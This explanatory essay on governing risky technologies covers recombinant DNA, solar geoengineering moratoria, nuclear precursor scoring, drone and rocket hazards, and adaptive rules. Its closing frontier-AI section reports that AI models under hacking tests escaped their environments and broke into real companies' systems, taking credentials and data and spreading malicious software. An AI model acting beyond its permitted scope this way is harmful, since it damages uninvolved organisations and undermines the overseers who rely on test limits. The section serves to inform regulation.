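Scientists tested parts of this guess directly. In British studies, volunteers drank the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it disappeared from their guts within days. At NIH, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. They chose polyoma because a tiny dose of the virus infects a mouse, so even a rare escape of the viral genes should have shown up.

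Their group reported in 1979 that feeding mice the bacteria did not infect them. Injecting some forms of the combined DNA did cause infections, though far less readily than the virus itself. Critics saw this as evidence of a new route of infection, but most biologists concluded that putting the viral DNA into bacteria had made it much less dangerous.

NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1979 and several times after that. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. The first authorized outdoor release of an engineered bacterium in the United States did not come until 1987.

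### A narrow agenda

The organizers of Asilomar limited the meeting to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons, the genetic alteration of people and the question of who would profit. Most participants wanted to do the experiments they were judging. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to study them. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the work with a few extra precautions. Its conclusion suggests that the scientists had not badly misjudged the laboratory risk, but the board, like the Asilomar conference, could not settle the wider questions.

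The narrow agenda made the pause easier to end. Researchers could test whether a bacterium can infect a mouse, but a moratorium that had to wait for agreement on altering human genes might still be in force. However, when the people who want to proceed set the agenda, they tend to include the questions they expect to be able to answer.

### What Pinatubo can and cannot show

Researchers can't isolate the climate in a laboratory, so the best evidence on stratospheric aerosol injection comes from volcanoes. *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (Erbach, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines sent 17 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the atmosphere. The gas turned into droplets of sulfuric acid that reflected sunlight and cooled the Earth by up to 0.5°C for about a year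 and a half.

The Pinatubo eruption leaves little doubt that sulfur in the stratosphere cools the planet. It also provided a test of climate models. Early in 1992, NASA scientists led by James Hansen forecast a cooling of about half a degree, which occurred roughly when they predicted. The eruption had side effects too. The lower stratosphere warmed, the ozone layer thinned, and less rain fell over land the following year.

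But one eruption is a short pulse, while geoengineering would have to continue for decades. The oceans take years to respond, and most of the droplets from Pinatubo fell out before the surface finished cooling, so a permanent layer should cool the Earth more than a brief one. However, new droplets in a permanent layer would collide with old ones and grow, and large droplets reflect less light per tonne and fall sooner. Model simulations suggest that a Pinatubo-sized injection every year would cool the Earth by up to 1°C, but no eruption has lasted long enough to check this.

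Pinatubo is also a single case, and it coincided with an El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world), so it is hard to say how much of the lost rain was due to the volcano. Regulators can learn almost nothing from it about ending a long program. Greenhouse gases would have kept building up while the layer masked their warming effect, so if injection stopped suddenly, decades of masked warming could occur within one or two decades. Climate scientists call this *termination shock*.

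A volcanic eruption closely resembles stratospheric geoengineering in mechanism but not in exposure. If engineers used a manufactured particle instead of sulfur, the mechanisms would also match less closely.

### The Convention's 2010 decision

In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision that many people call a moratorium on geoengineering. Under the decision, reproduced in the convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, governments should ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until it has an adequate scientific basis and they have properly considered the risks. This applies as long as there is no "science based, global, transparent and effective" regulation.

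The exemption covers small-scale research in a "controlled setting", if scientists need specific data and have thoroughly assessed the possible effects beforehand. The research must also respect the convention's rule that a country may not damage the environment of others. The decision does not define "small-scale" or specify whether a balloon in the open air can count as a controlled setting. A footnote defines geoengineering as technologies that reduce sunlight or store carbon *on a large scale*, so a scientist could also argue that a small release is not geoengineering.

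The decision has little legal force. It opens by inviting governments "to consider the guidance below", according to their own circumstances and priorities. No international body rules on individual projects. When the convention's secretariat asked what countries had done in response, it heard from Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia. The parties noted in a 2016 decision that "very few" had replied (the text is available through InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental treaties).

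The United States signed the convention in 1993 but never ratified it. The decision also invites "other Governments" to consider the guidance, but an American company or agency can ignore it without putting the United States in breach of the convention.

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted firmer language in *Biodiversity and climate change* (2024), which reaffirmed the earlier text and urged them to implement it. ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) welcomed this as a clear message of precaution. The group also reports that the parties dropped a passage on serious and irreversible harm, proposed by Pacific island countries, because Saudi Arabia objected. Erbach calls the result a de facto moratorium, while SRM360 considers that label misleading. SRM360 is right about the law, since "urges" creates no obligation, but the decision still gives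 opponents an agreed text to cite against any project.

### SCoPEx

Researchers at Harvard University proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, in 2014. A balloon would release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, and instruments would measure how the particles spread and changed the air around them. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, notes that an ordinary airplane flight releases more material than the experiment would. Talati sat on the independent committee that Harvard set up in 2019 to advise on the project.

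In 2021 the team planned to fly the balloon in northern Sweden to test the equipment, without releasing anything. Leaders of the Sami, the Indigenous people of the region, objected strongly, and the committee recommended against going ahead. The team called off the flight, considered moving to the United States, and ended the project in March 2024.

The empty balloon posed almost no physical danger. The Sami leaders objected to its purpose, and a safety assessment could not resolve that objection. Harvard had also created the committee five years after the first proposal, when the design already existed and the people affected could only accept or reject it.

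University of Washington researchers sprayed sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten low clouds. They made sure the work was legal but did not consult the public first. Local officials learned the experiment's full scope from news reports and stopped it in 2024, although independent studies found no harm to health or the environment.

### Make Sunsets

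In 2022 the founder of the American company Make Sunsets launched balloons from Baja California in Mexico without asking anyone for permission. Each carried a few grams of sulfur dioxide but no instruments to show whether the gas had reached the stratosphere, so the flights produced no useful data. The company sells "cooling credits" and says that one gram of the gas offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. Even if this is correct, the carbon dioxide goes on warming the Earth for centuries, so a buyer would have to pay again every year.

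In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments, but according to SRM360 it is unclear whether it ever did. Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States, where a 1971 law requires people to report attempts to modify the weather but not to get permission for them. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded details of the company's operations. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman 2026) reports that the company has enough cash for 13 more months.

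State legislators have reacted more strongly than the federal government. Thirty-seven states have considered bans on geoengineering since 2023, by SRM360's count, and Erbach reports that four have adopted them. Many sponsors appear to have been trying to stop "chemtrails." Their bills use the language of that conspiracy theory, which holds that the trails behind airplanes are chemicals that someone is secretly spraying. Because no such spraying is happening, the bans have little immediate effect, but they usually have no exemption for research, so they also stop a university from releasing a kilogram of chalk in an experiment.

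### Research money and a European moratorium

The United Kingdom chose to fund outdoor research. In 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £56.8 million to about 20 projects on cooling the climate, including five small outdoor experiments. In one of them, a balloon would carry tiny samples of mineral dust into the stratosphere and bring them back for analysis without releasing any. An independent committee that includes Talati oversees the work. Its authority comes from ARIA's funding, so it covers only researchers whom ARIA funds.

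The European Union's chief scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment in December 2024, with an exemption for small, carefully regulated outdoor experiments. The European Parliament supported an EU-wide moratorium the following year, and in April 2026 the EU's national governments also called for a moratorium on deployment. The main proposals differ most in how they would end:

| Proposal | What it halts | What may continue | What ends it |
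|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists' letter, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | Other recombinant DNA work | Better evidence or better containment |
| Biodiversity convention, 2010 | Geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | Small studies in a controlled setting | Adequate science and consideration of the risks |
| Non-Use Agreement, proposed by academics in 2022 | Deployment, outdoor experiments, public research funding and patents | Indoor research without public money | Nothing stated |
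| Climate Overshoot Commission, 2023 | Activities that risk significant harm across borders | Small outdoor experiments | Strong science and adequate governance |
| EU scientific advisers, 2024 | Deployment and large experiments | Small outdoor experiments | Scientific and political consensus |

A condition of "consensus" can give a veto to anyone who disagrees, even though it sounds moderate. The biologists could end their pause quickly because they had asked for either knowledge of the risks or containment. A particle layer around the whole Earth can't be contained, so a similar pause on stratospheric geoengineering could end only with knowledge of the risks.

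### Stardust

Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company founded in 2023, has raised $75 million from private investors. It is developing reflective particles, equipment to spread them and instruments to track them, and it hopes to sell the technology to governments. Because the company does not depend on public research money, it is not bound by the kind of funding conditions that made the NIH guidelines effective.

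In April 2026 the company published safety requirements for systems like its own, along with principles that it calls a voluntary code of conduct, according to E&E News' *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, set out numerical limits:

| Effect | Proposed limit | Company's reasoning |
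|---|---|---|
| Change in the ozone layer, averaged over most of the globe | 1 Dobson unit (the layer averages about 300) | It varies naturally by more than 3 from year to year |
| Temperature change in the tropical lower stratosphere | 1.5°C | Eruptions such as Pinatubo caused similar warming |
| Error in the reflected sunlight over each hemisphere | 0.2 watts per square meter | A larger imbalance could shift tropical rain belts |
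| Cooling effect left after a sudden halt | About a third after one year, almost none after five | Operators must be able to stop |

Stating the thresholds as numbers lets other people dispute them. Marianna Linz of Reflective, a nonprofit that promotes research on the subject, called some of them "somewhat arbitrary" in SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*. Waxman and colleagues concede that the ozone limit is slightly below what current instruments can detect as a trend, so a regulator might be unable to tell whether an operator had broken it. They also defer the question of how confident anyone should be that a system meets the limits.

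In the same article, Talati objected that a company can't claim to be transparent while keeping its particle secret. Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, promised to disclose it within months, and the company began publishing its research in May. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026) describes particles designed to meet the safety requirements, but the objection that a developer is writing its own rules still applies.

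Accounts of the company's tests conflict. It had planned to begin "contained" outdoor experiments in April 2026. *Stardust Solutions*, an anonymous web page hostile to the company, says the plan was to release particles inside a modified airplane about 18 kilometers up. In May, Yedvab said that Stardust had tested its particles only in the laboratory, and would test them outdoors only in partnership with a government that set the rules. SRM360's *Stardust*, an entry in a list of outdoor experiments, says the company appears to have already done some outdoor experiments. Several groups have proposed a public register of tests, which would settle such questions.

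*From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026), by Stardust scientists and a Columbia law professor, also proposes a sequence of tests. The first would be minuscule releases to check the particles and instruments. Two or three countries would then release particles with chemical tags and try to identify one another's in air samples. Next, more countries would join for larger releases, still too small to affect the climate detectably, and practice settling disputes. Governments would consider a pilot large enough to have a detectable effect only after these steps. Yahav and colleagues call deployment premature.

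### How small is small?

None of the exemptions in the table of proposals comes with a limit in kilograms. Figures from Waxman and colleagues make it possible to work out what such a limit would mean. Reflecting 1 percent of sunlight takes about one-millionth of a gram of their particles above each square centimeter of the Earth. The Earth's surface is about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ square centimeters, so the total is

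5.1 × 10¹⁸ × 10⁻⁶ = 5.1 × 10¹² grams, or about 5 million tonnes

By their estimate this would offset the greenhouse warming since 1850, which is a little over 1°C. Taking 1°C as a round number and assuming that cooling rises in proportion to mass gives:

| Activity | Particles in the stratosphere | Eventual global cooling if someone maintained the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical proposed research release | 1 kilogram | 0.0000000002°C |
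| SCoPEx | A few kilograms | Under 0.000000001°C |
| Smallest layer that Stardust wants instruments to measure accurately worldwide | 50,000 tonnes | 0.01°C |
| Stardust's intermediate pilot | 500,000 tonnes | 0.1°C |
| Reflecting 1 percent of sunlight | 5 million tonnes | 1°C |

A real experiment would cool the Earth less than the table shows, because nobody would replace the particles as they fell. SCoPEx would have released far less material than the smallest pilot. A limit of 100 tonnes, more than 10,000 times what SCoPEx would have released, would correspond to only 0.00002°C of cooling. If climate effects were the only concern, a regulator could allow much larger experiments than the public has accepted.

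A workable threshold would combine a limit on mass at a given altitude with a list of approved materials, because mass alone is not a sufficient measure. Altitude affects how long particles stay in the air. The Alameda project could have sprayed up to 100 tons of salt a year, but salt near the sea surface falls out within days, while particles in the stratosphere stay for a year or more. The material matters too, since a few kilograms of something toxic could harm people nearby. The threshold would also need a yearly limit for all experiments together, so that nobody could split a large release into many small ones.

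### Why harmless tests reveal so little

Small experiments can answer some important questions. Scientists can measure whether particles clump together, whether a nozzle produces particles of the right size, and whether the particles' surfaces speed up reactions that destroy ozone. They can also test toxicity in the laboratory. A bad result can be enough to reject a material, so testing a kilogram of it may prevent a serious mistake. Waxman and colleagues think that such work can settle much of the uncertainty about health and atmospheric chemistry.

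They also state that it cannot determine the effect on the climate. To see why, suppose that the Earth's average temperature varies randomly by about 0.1°C from year to year. Scientists compare the average of *n* years before a test with the average of *n* years during it. If *s* is the yearly variation, the standard error of the difference is

*s* × √(2/*n*)

For a cooling of *d* to stand out, it should be at least twice this error, which means that

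*n* = 8*s*² / *d*²

A cooling of 1°C would be obvious within a year. Detecting a cooling of 0.1°C would require a test lasting 8 years, and detecting 0.01°C would require one lasting 800. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the steady warming from greenhouse gases and the years the oceans take to respond. Changes in rainfall would be harder to detect because rainfall in a single region varies much more than temperature, and people would care most about whether the monsoon failed.

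On this estimate, a test would have to keep around half a million tonnes of particles in the air for most of a decade to reveal anything about the climate. Many people would reasonably call that deployment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Solar Radiation Modification* describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because large tests might cause the harm they were meant to investigate.

With recombinant DNA, the same experiment could be both safe and informative, because a cage of mice would show whether bacteria could spread a virus's genes. The 2010 decision on geoengineering exempts only small studies, but it stays in place until there is an adequate scientific basis for the activity as a whole. Read strictly, it requires evidence that those small studies can't produce. Models and observations of volcanic eruptions can provide some of that evidence, but governments would still have to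 decide how much uncertainty they will accept before a large test.

### A ban, research under rules, or no pause

People who want a ban on stratospheric geoengineering point out that it would affect everyone, including those who had refused it. In July 2025 all 54 African countries reaffirmed their support for a non-use agreement. A program might have to continue for a century, and if it broke down, later generations would face rapid warming, known as termination shock. Opponents also fear that research makes deployment seem normal and weakens efforts to cut emissions. The French Academy of Sciences opposes research on specific methods partly for this reason.

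The evidence for that last fear is thin. Erbach cites an experiment with almost 2,300 people in which learning about solar geoengineering did not change their behavior or their views on climate policy, though governments and oil companies may respond differently. The objection about consent is much stronger, but it applies to cooling the planet and hardly at all to an experiment that releases a kilogram of chalk.

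Supporters of research under rules, including Talati, want to halt deployment while independent bodies approve and publish small experiments. They argue that a desperate government might otherwise use the technology without understanding it, and that halting public research may not stop secret work. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026) proposes 45 research activities to help governments decide whether to use stratospheric aerosol injection or rule it out. Research under rules is the most reasonable position for now, provided its supporters are honest about how much will remain unknown. The rules also need to cover private companies, or they will restrain only researchers who were already willing to ask permission.

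Opponents of a pause argue that a formal moratorium would be hard to lift and would bind only the scrupulous, while the Earth warms by about 0.35°C a decade. Hardly anyone argues for cooling the planet immediately, but impatience is growing. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October 2026 to discuss intervening in the climate. Joshua Elliott, whose program organized the meeting, said that existing plans could no longer lead to a safe climate. Kushnir (2026), a scientist at Stardust, writes in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would require.

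A pause on deployment has little downside at present, because the aircraft needed for a large program would take about a decade to develop. The downside would grow as the technology matured, particularly if the moratorium discouraged people from developing it. The EU's advisers recommended reassessing the evidence every five to ten years. If governments made the moratorium expire on that schedule unless they voted to renew it, they would have to defend the pause with current evidence each time.

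## Watching for warning signs and revising the rule

When a regulator allows limited use of a new technology, small things usually go wrong before anything goes badly wrong. A valve sticks and someone closes another one in time, or a rocket breaks up and the debris misses every airplane. These are precursors, events or measurements that show part of the path to an accident but fall short of one. Precursors are more common than accidents, so a regulator can learn from them sooner if it can work out how close each one came to an accident.

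### Scoring a near miss

For more than 40 years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analyzed accident precursors as they appear. The Lewis panel urged it to do so in 1978. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

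The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Analysts start with a real event at a plant and ask what else would have had to fail to damage the reactor core. They adjust a computer model of that plant, built from event trees and fault trees, to match the event. Anything that failed gets a failure probability of 1, while anything that worked keeps its ordinary failure probability because it might not work next time. The result is the *conditional* probability of core damage, the chance of damage given what had already gone wrong.

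Take the invented cooling system used earlier to explain fault trees. It has two pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 100, and a shared power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000. Suppose a pipe breaks and pump A does not start, but pump B cools the core and nobody is hurt. Core damage would have required pump B or the power supply to fail as well:

0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011, or about 1 in 90

The method also covers equipment that was broken when nobody needed it. Suppose a test shows that pump A has been out of order for three months, during which no pipe broke. Pipes break once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the missing pump raised the chance that cooling would fail from 0.0011 to 0.011. The added probability of core damage is

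0.25 years × 0.001 × (0.011 − 0.0011) = 2.5 in a million

The NRC sorts events by this number:

| Probability of core damage | NRC's term |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1 million | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

The broken pump alone would be an ordinary precursor, and the pipe break with one pump missing would be a significant one. The lowest threshold can be higher for reactor shutdowns, so that routine shutdowns don't count as precursors.

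In 2024 American nuclear plants filed 165 event reports. Reviewers screened out 141 of them, and analysts found nine precursors among the other 24, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). An inspection added a tenth. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the program began, and none of them was significant. The latest significant precursor on the NRC's list dates from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that the lid of its reactor vessel had badly deteriorated.

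A score is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. Most of the plant models still leave out fires inside the plant, so analysts have to assess those separately. Yet one of the highest scores on the list, 0.4, is for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which an engineer started while checking for air leaks with a candle.

### Davis-Besse, 1977

Davis-Besse had also been the site of the best-known precursor in nuclear history. On September 24, 1977, a false signal cut the flow of water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. A relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. The water level in one part of the system rose while the pressure fell. The operators apparently relied on the rising level and interfered with the emergency cooling. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a backup valve and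 stopped the leak. The reactor was running at 9 percent of full power, and the event did no serious harm.

An NRC worksheet on the event says it would have led toward core damage if the operators had also failed to close the backup valve. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, on a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. A control room light showed that the stuck valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They left the backup valve open for more than two hours and cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

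Several people had understood the danger before the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island quotes the warning from the engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, who wrote that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out the likelihood of the operators' mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, sent a similar analysis to Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. Both had investigated the event at Davis-Besse, but neither told other plants what their operators should do.

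Nobody calculated a score for Davis-Besse at the time, and a score alone might not have helped. The NRC later scored the event at 1 in 1,000, barely enough to count as a significant precursor. Of the 15 significant precursors the NRC lists for 1977 and 1978, 11 scored higher. The most important fact about Davis-Besse was that trained operators had misread their instruments in a way that others were likely to repeat. Someone had to read the account of the event to learn that, and then send it to every plant with the same design.

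### Adding up the scores

The scores are more useful when added together. Each one is a probability of core damage, so their sum is roughly the number of damaged cores a regulator should have expected. The NRC's list contains 28 significant precursors from 1973 until the Three Mile Island accident. Their scores add up to about 0.9, and one core was damaged.

American reactors had by then run for a little over 400 reactor-years, so the precursors implied core damage about once in 450 reactor-years. That gave reason to doubt the Rasmussen team's estimate of once in 17,000 reactor-years.

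This sum is a rough guide. The NRC scored these events after Three Mile Island, when analysts knew what to look for. The Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California account for 0.7 of the 0.9, so a large error in either score would cause a large error in the total.

### Drone sightings

Pilots' reports of drones are a much worse indicator. A drone close to an airliner is a precursor to a collision, but the FAA can seldom confirm that there was a drone. It had collected more than 20,000 sighting reports by July 2025, according to *UAS Sightings Report Power BI Tool* (2025).

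The Government Accountability Office's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* examined 6,117 drone reports from February 2014 to April 2018. It explains that radar usually misses small drones and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rarely finds the drone or its pilot. The FAA generally did not try to verify the reports. Some pilots said that a drone had hit their aircraft, but investigators found that a bird, another object or a structural failure had caused the damage.

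Even people who accepted the reports disagreed about what they meant. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobbyists, searched them for phrases such as "near miss" and counted about 4 percent as near misses. Researchers at Bard College looked at largely the same reports and counted 36 percent as close encounters, a category that included any drone within 500 feet and any case in which the pilot swerved.

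Pilots also miss many drones. In a test at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, pilots approaching a runway spotted only 3 of 22 motionless drones, according to AviationPros. The number of reports therefore depends on how many drones are flying, how many pilots notice them, how many mistake something else for a drone, and how many report what they saw.

Seasonal variation is another reason the latest figures are easy to misread. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) lists 320 sightings near airports in the first quarter of 2026 and 601 in the second. But there were 617 in the second quarter of 2025, so the rise is mostly seasonal. In June 2026, a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet while approaching New York, and an inspection found no damage.

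Researchers near one major American airport collected better data by comparing signals from drones with the positions that aircraft broadcast over 36 months. This method measures the distance in each encounter, including those that no pilot saw, but it misses drones that the receiver cannot detect.

### Starship and the airlines

On January 16, 2025, the upper stage of SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, caught fire and exploded during a test flight from Texas. A pilot flying from Miami to the Dominican Republic filmed the debris from 37,000 feet. ProPublica reports that surprised pilots called air traffic controllers, while other controllers warned of falling wreckage. The debris hit no airplanes, but a collision would have been a disaster.

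The FAA allowed another flight in March, while the investigation of the first failure was still open, and that rocket broke up too. For the next flight, in May, the agency lengthened the area closed to aircraft from about 885 nautical miles to about 1,600. It also required SpaceX to launch outside the busiest hours for air traffic.

In January 2026 the FAA sent airlines a safety alert, *Airspace Management Considerations Space Launch Activities*. When a space vehicle breaks up, controllers can close a *debris response area* to aircraft. The alert warns that debris has fallen near these areas as well as inside them, and tells pilots to use "extreme caution" nearby. Controllers do not set up these areas over oceans beyond radar coverage, so crews there have to rely on broadcast warnings and their own planning.

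Closing airspace can also endanger flights. ProPublica found that several airplanes began to run low on fuel after the January 2025 explosion, and that at least one declared an emergency and crossed the closed area to reach an airport. The alert therefore advises airlines to carry enough fuel to wait.

These breakups were much better evidence than drone sightings because nobody doubted that they had happened, and the FAA licenses every launch, so it knows how many launches there are. It licensed more than 200 launches and reentries in fiscal 2025, up from 146 the year before, according to Astronomy's *FAA warns ‘catastrophic’ spaceflight mishaps pose threat to aircraft* (2026). Even so, the larger closure came only after a second breakup.

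### Choosing an indicator

An indicator has to be a step in a sequence that could end in the accident, so a fault that could never lead there doesn't count, however often it occurs. An event qualifies if an analyst can name the remaining steps, as the NRC's analysts do, and estimate roughly how likely they are.

To calculate how often incidents occur, regulators need to know how much a technology is used. The NRC knows how long each reactor has run, but the FAA does not know how many hours drones fly or how many flights its waiver holders made.

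People will keep quiet about their own mistakes unless they are protected when they report them. American pilots can report problems confidentially to NASA, which runs the system so that the FAA does not learn who they are. Reporting also gives them immunity from FAA penalties under certain conditions. The system has worked less well for drones. Of the 246 drone incidents reported to NASA between January 2005 and August 2016, drone pilots reported only 38.

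Voluntary reports can reveal a hazard that nobody had listed, but they can't show how common it is. NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, and cautions that these could be more than half of all such cases or only a small fraction. A regulator that wants to know how often something happens has to require reports for a clearly defined set of events, as the NRC does. It can still keep a confidential system for everything else.

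Finally, the regulator should decide in advance what it will do when the indicator reaches a certain level. Otherwise each near miss can make the next one seem more acceptable. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the space shuttle on many flights, and because the shuttle returned safely each time, NASA managers began to see the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in Columbia's wing, and all seven astronauts died.

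### The dispute over Heinrich's ratio

Some safety specialists doubt that people can learn much about disasters from small events. The dispute goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many companies read this as a law and concluded that cutting small accidents would cut large ones in the same proportion.

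Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check the figures, and later researchers have found very different ratios in different industries. The more serious objection is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. At BP's refinery in Texas City, managers took a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. In 2005 workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and the explosion killed 15 people. The injury rate, which counted accidents such as falls and cut hands, did not measure the condition of the tower's alarms.

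The objection is right about simple counts. A regulator that only counted precursors from 2015 to 2024 would have put its effort in the wrong place. The NRC calculates that two of the 74 precursors in that period made up about 65 percent of the total risk. Both began when a plant lost its outside power supply. Preventing one of them would have lowered the total risk by about a third, while preventing half of the other 72 would have lowered it by about 17 percent.

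The objection is much weaker against precursors that analysts have weighted by how close they came to a particular accident. The precursor at Davis-Besse and the accident at Three Mile Island shared a mechanism, as do a rocket breakup whose debris misses an airplane and one whose debris hits it. But a disaster that can happen in a single step may have no precursor. The first release of a gene drive that spreads from a few mosquitoes could be such a case.

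### A man with a red flag

Evidence from precursors is of little use if the rule can't change. Britain's Locomotive Acts are an example of a first rule that stayed in force after the reason for it had gone. Under the 1865 act, a self-propelled vehicle on a public road needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns.

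This rule was defensible for the vehicles of the time, which were steam engines weighing many tons. They damaged roads and frightened horses, and the person in front could warn riders and help them control their animals. In 1878 Parliament dropped the general requirement for a flag and cut the distance to 20 yards. But when light gasoline cars arrived in the 1890s, the law still treated them as steam engines. Parliament did not exempt vehicles under three tons until 1896, when it let them travel at up to 14 miles per hour.

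The 1865 act was a temporary law, but Parliament kept renewing it along with a batch of other expiring laws, which took much less effort than reconsidering it.

### Writing change into the rule

Legislators have three common ways to make a rule change, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts:

| Device | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | The old rule continues | The agency can miss the date or change nothing |
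| Expiry clause | The rule lapses | Renewal can become routine, or a useful rule can disappear by neglect |
| Automatic trigger | The rule changes when an indicator reaches a set level | A bad indicator changes the rule for no good reason |

The learning period for commercial spaceflight has an expiry clause, but Congress has extended it several times. An automatic trigger avoids repeated extensions but requires a reliable indicator. For example, if drone rules tightened whenever quarterly sightings rose by half, they would have tightened in the spring of 2026, when sightings rose because the weather improved.

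None of these devices produces the evidence needed for a good revision. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programs that do both jobs, revising rules as knowledge improves and taking steps to improve that knowledge. They called this combination *planned adaptation* and found five programs that attempted it. It was rare, but the examples included air pollution, airplane safety and drug safety, according to the abstract reprinted in IRGC's *A short introdution to Planned Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018). (IRGC is the International Risk Governance Council.)

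Air pollution regulation shows how watching for warning signs and revising a rule can work together. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its main air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. In 1997 the EPA set its first standard for fine particles, relying heavily on two studies that linked them to early deaths. Industry groups disputed the studies, and a research institute funded jointly by the EPA and carmakers had a separate team reanalyze the data. That team confirmed the main findings in 2000, in time for the next review.

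In 1998 American regulators approved the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. In trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, compared with 1 of about 4,600 who did not get the vaccine. The difference was too small to prove that the vaccine was the cause, but officials knew to watch for the condition. By July 1999 they had 15 reports of it and advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while they investigated. The maker withdrew the vaccine that October. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran trials with more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk as large as the first vaccine's.

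### Why revisions come late

Officials have reasons to leave a rule alone even when the evidence has changed. If an agency loosens a rule and someone dies, the public will blame it, but the people who lose out when it keeps an unnecessary rule may never find out. In 1865 nobody was making the light cars that the Locomotive Acts would later hold back, so there were no manufacturers to argue for them.

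By the time there is evidence for tightening a rule, companies have built equipment to meet the existing version and will fight to keep it. Companies that have already paid to comply may also oppose loosening the rule, because a strict rule keeps out cheaper competitors.

Revising a rule is slow, whether the agency wants to tighten it or loosen it. An American agency normally has to publish a proposal, answer public comments, estimate costs and benefits, and prepare for a lawsuit. The FAA issued its first general drone rules in 2016 but didn't propose general rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight until 2025. An agency that expects each revision to take years has good reason to put off starting one. Money for collecting data is also easy to cut once a rule is in force.

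A deadline helps if someone outside the agency can enforce it. The EPA set a standard for larger particles in 1987 and should have reviewed it by 1992, but did not finish until 1997. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue over missed deadlines, and the EPA acted when it did because the American Lung Association had sued.

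## Frontier AI: the evidence that stands in for an accident record

By early December 2026, no AI model had caused a catastrophe. People had used AI for fraud and hacking, and several models had broken into real companies' computers during safety tests. Regulators can study those intrusions as precursors. For anything worse, they have to rely on substitutes for accident data, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, tests of its abilities, comparisons with older models and outside reviews.

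### Intrusions during tests

AI developers test whether a model can hack by having it retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its competitor Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organizations during six test runs. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

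In one incident, a model obtained login credentials and several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model broke into a company's application and stopped after identifying the company as real. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

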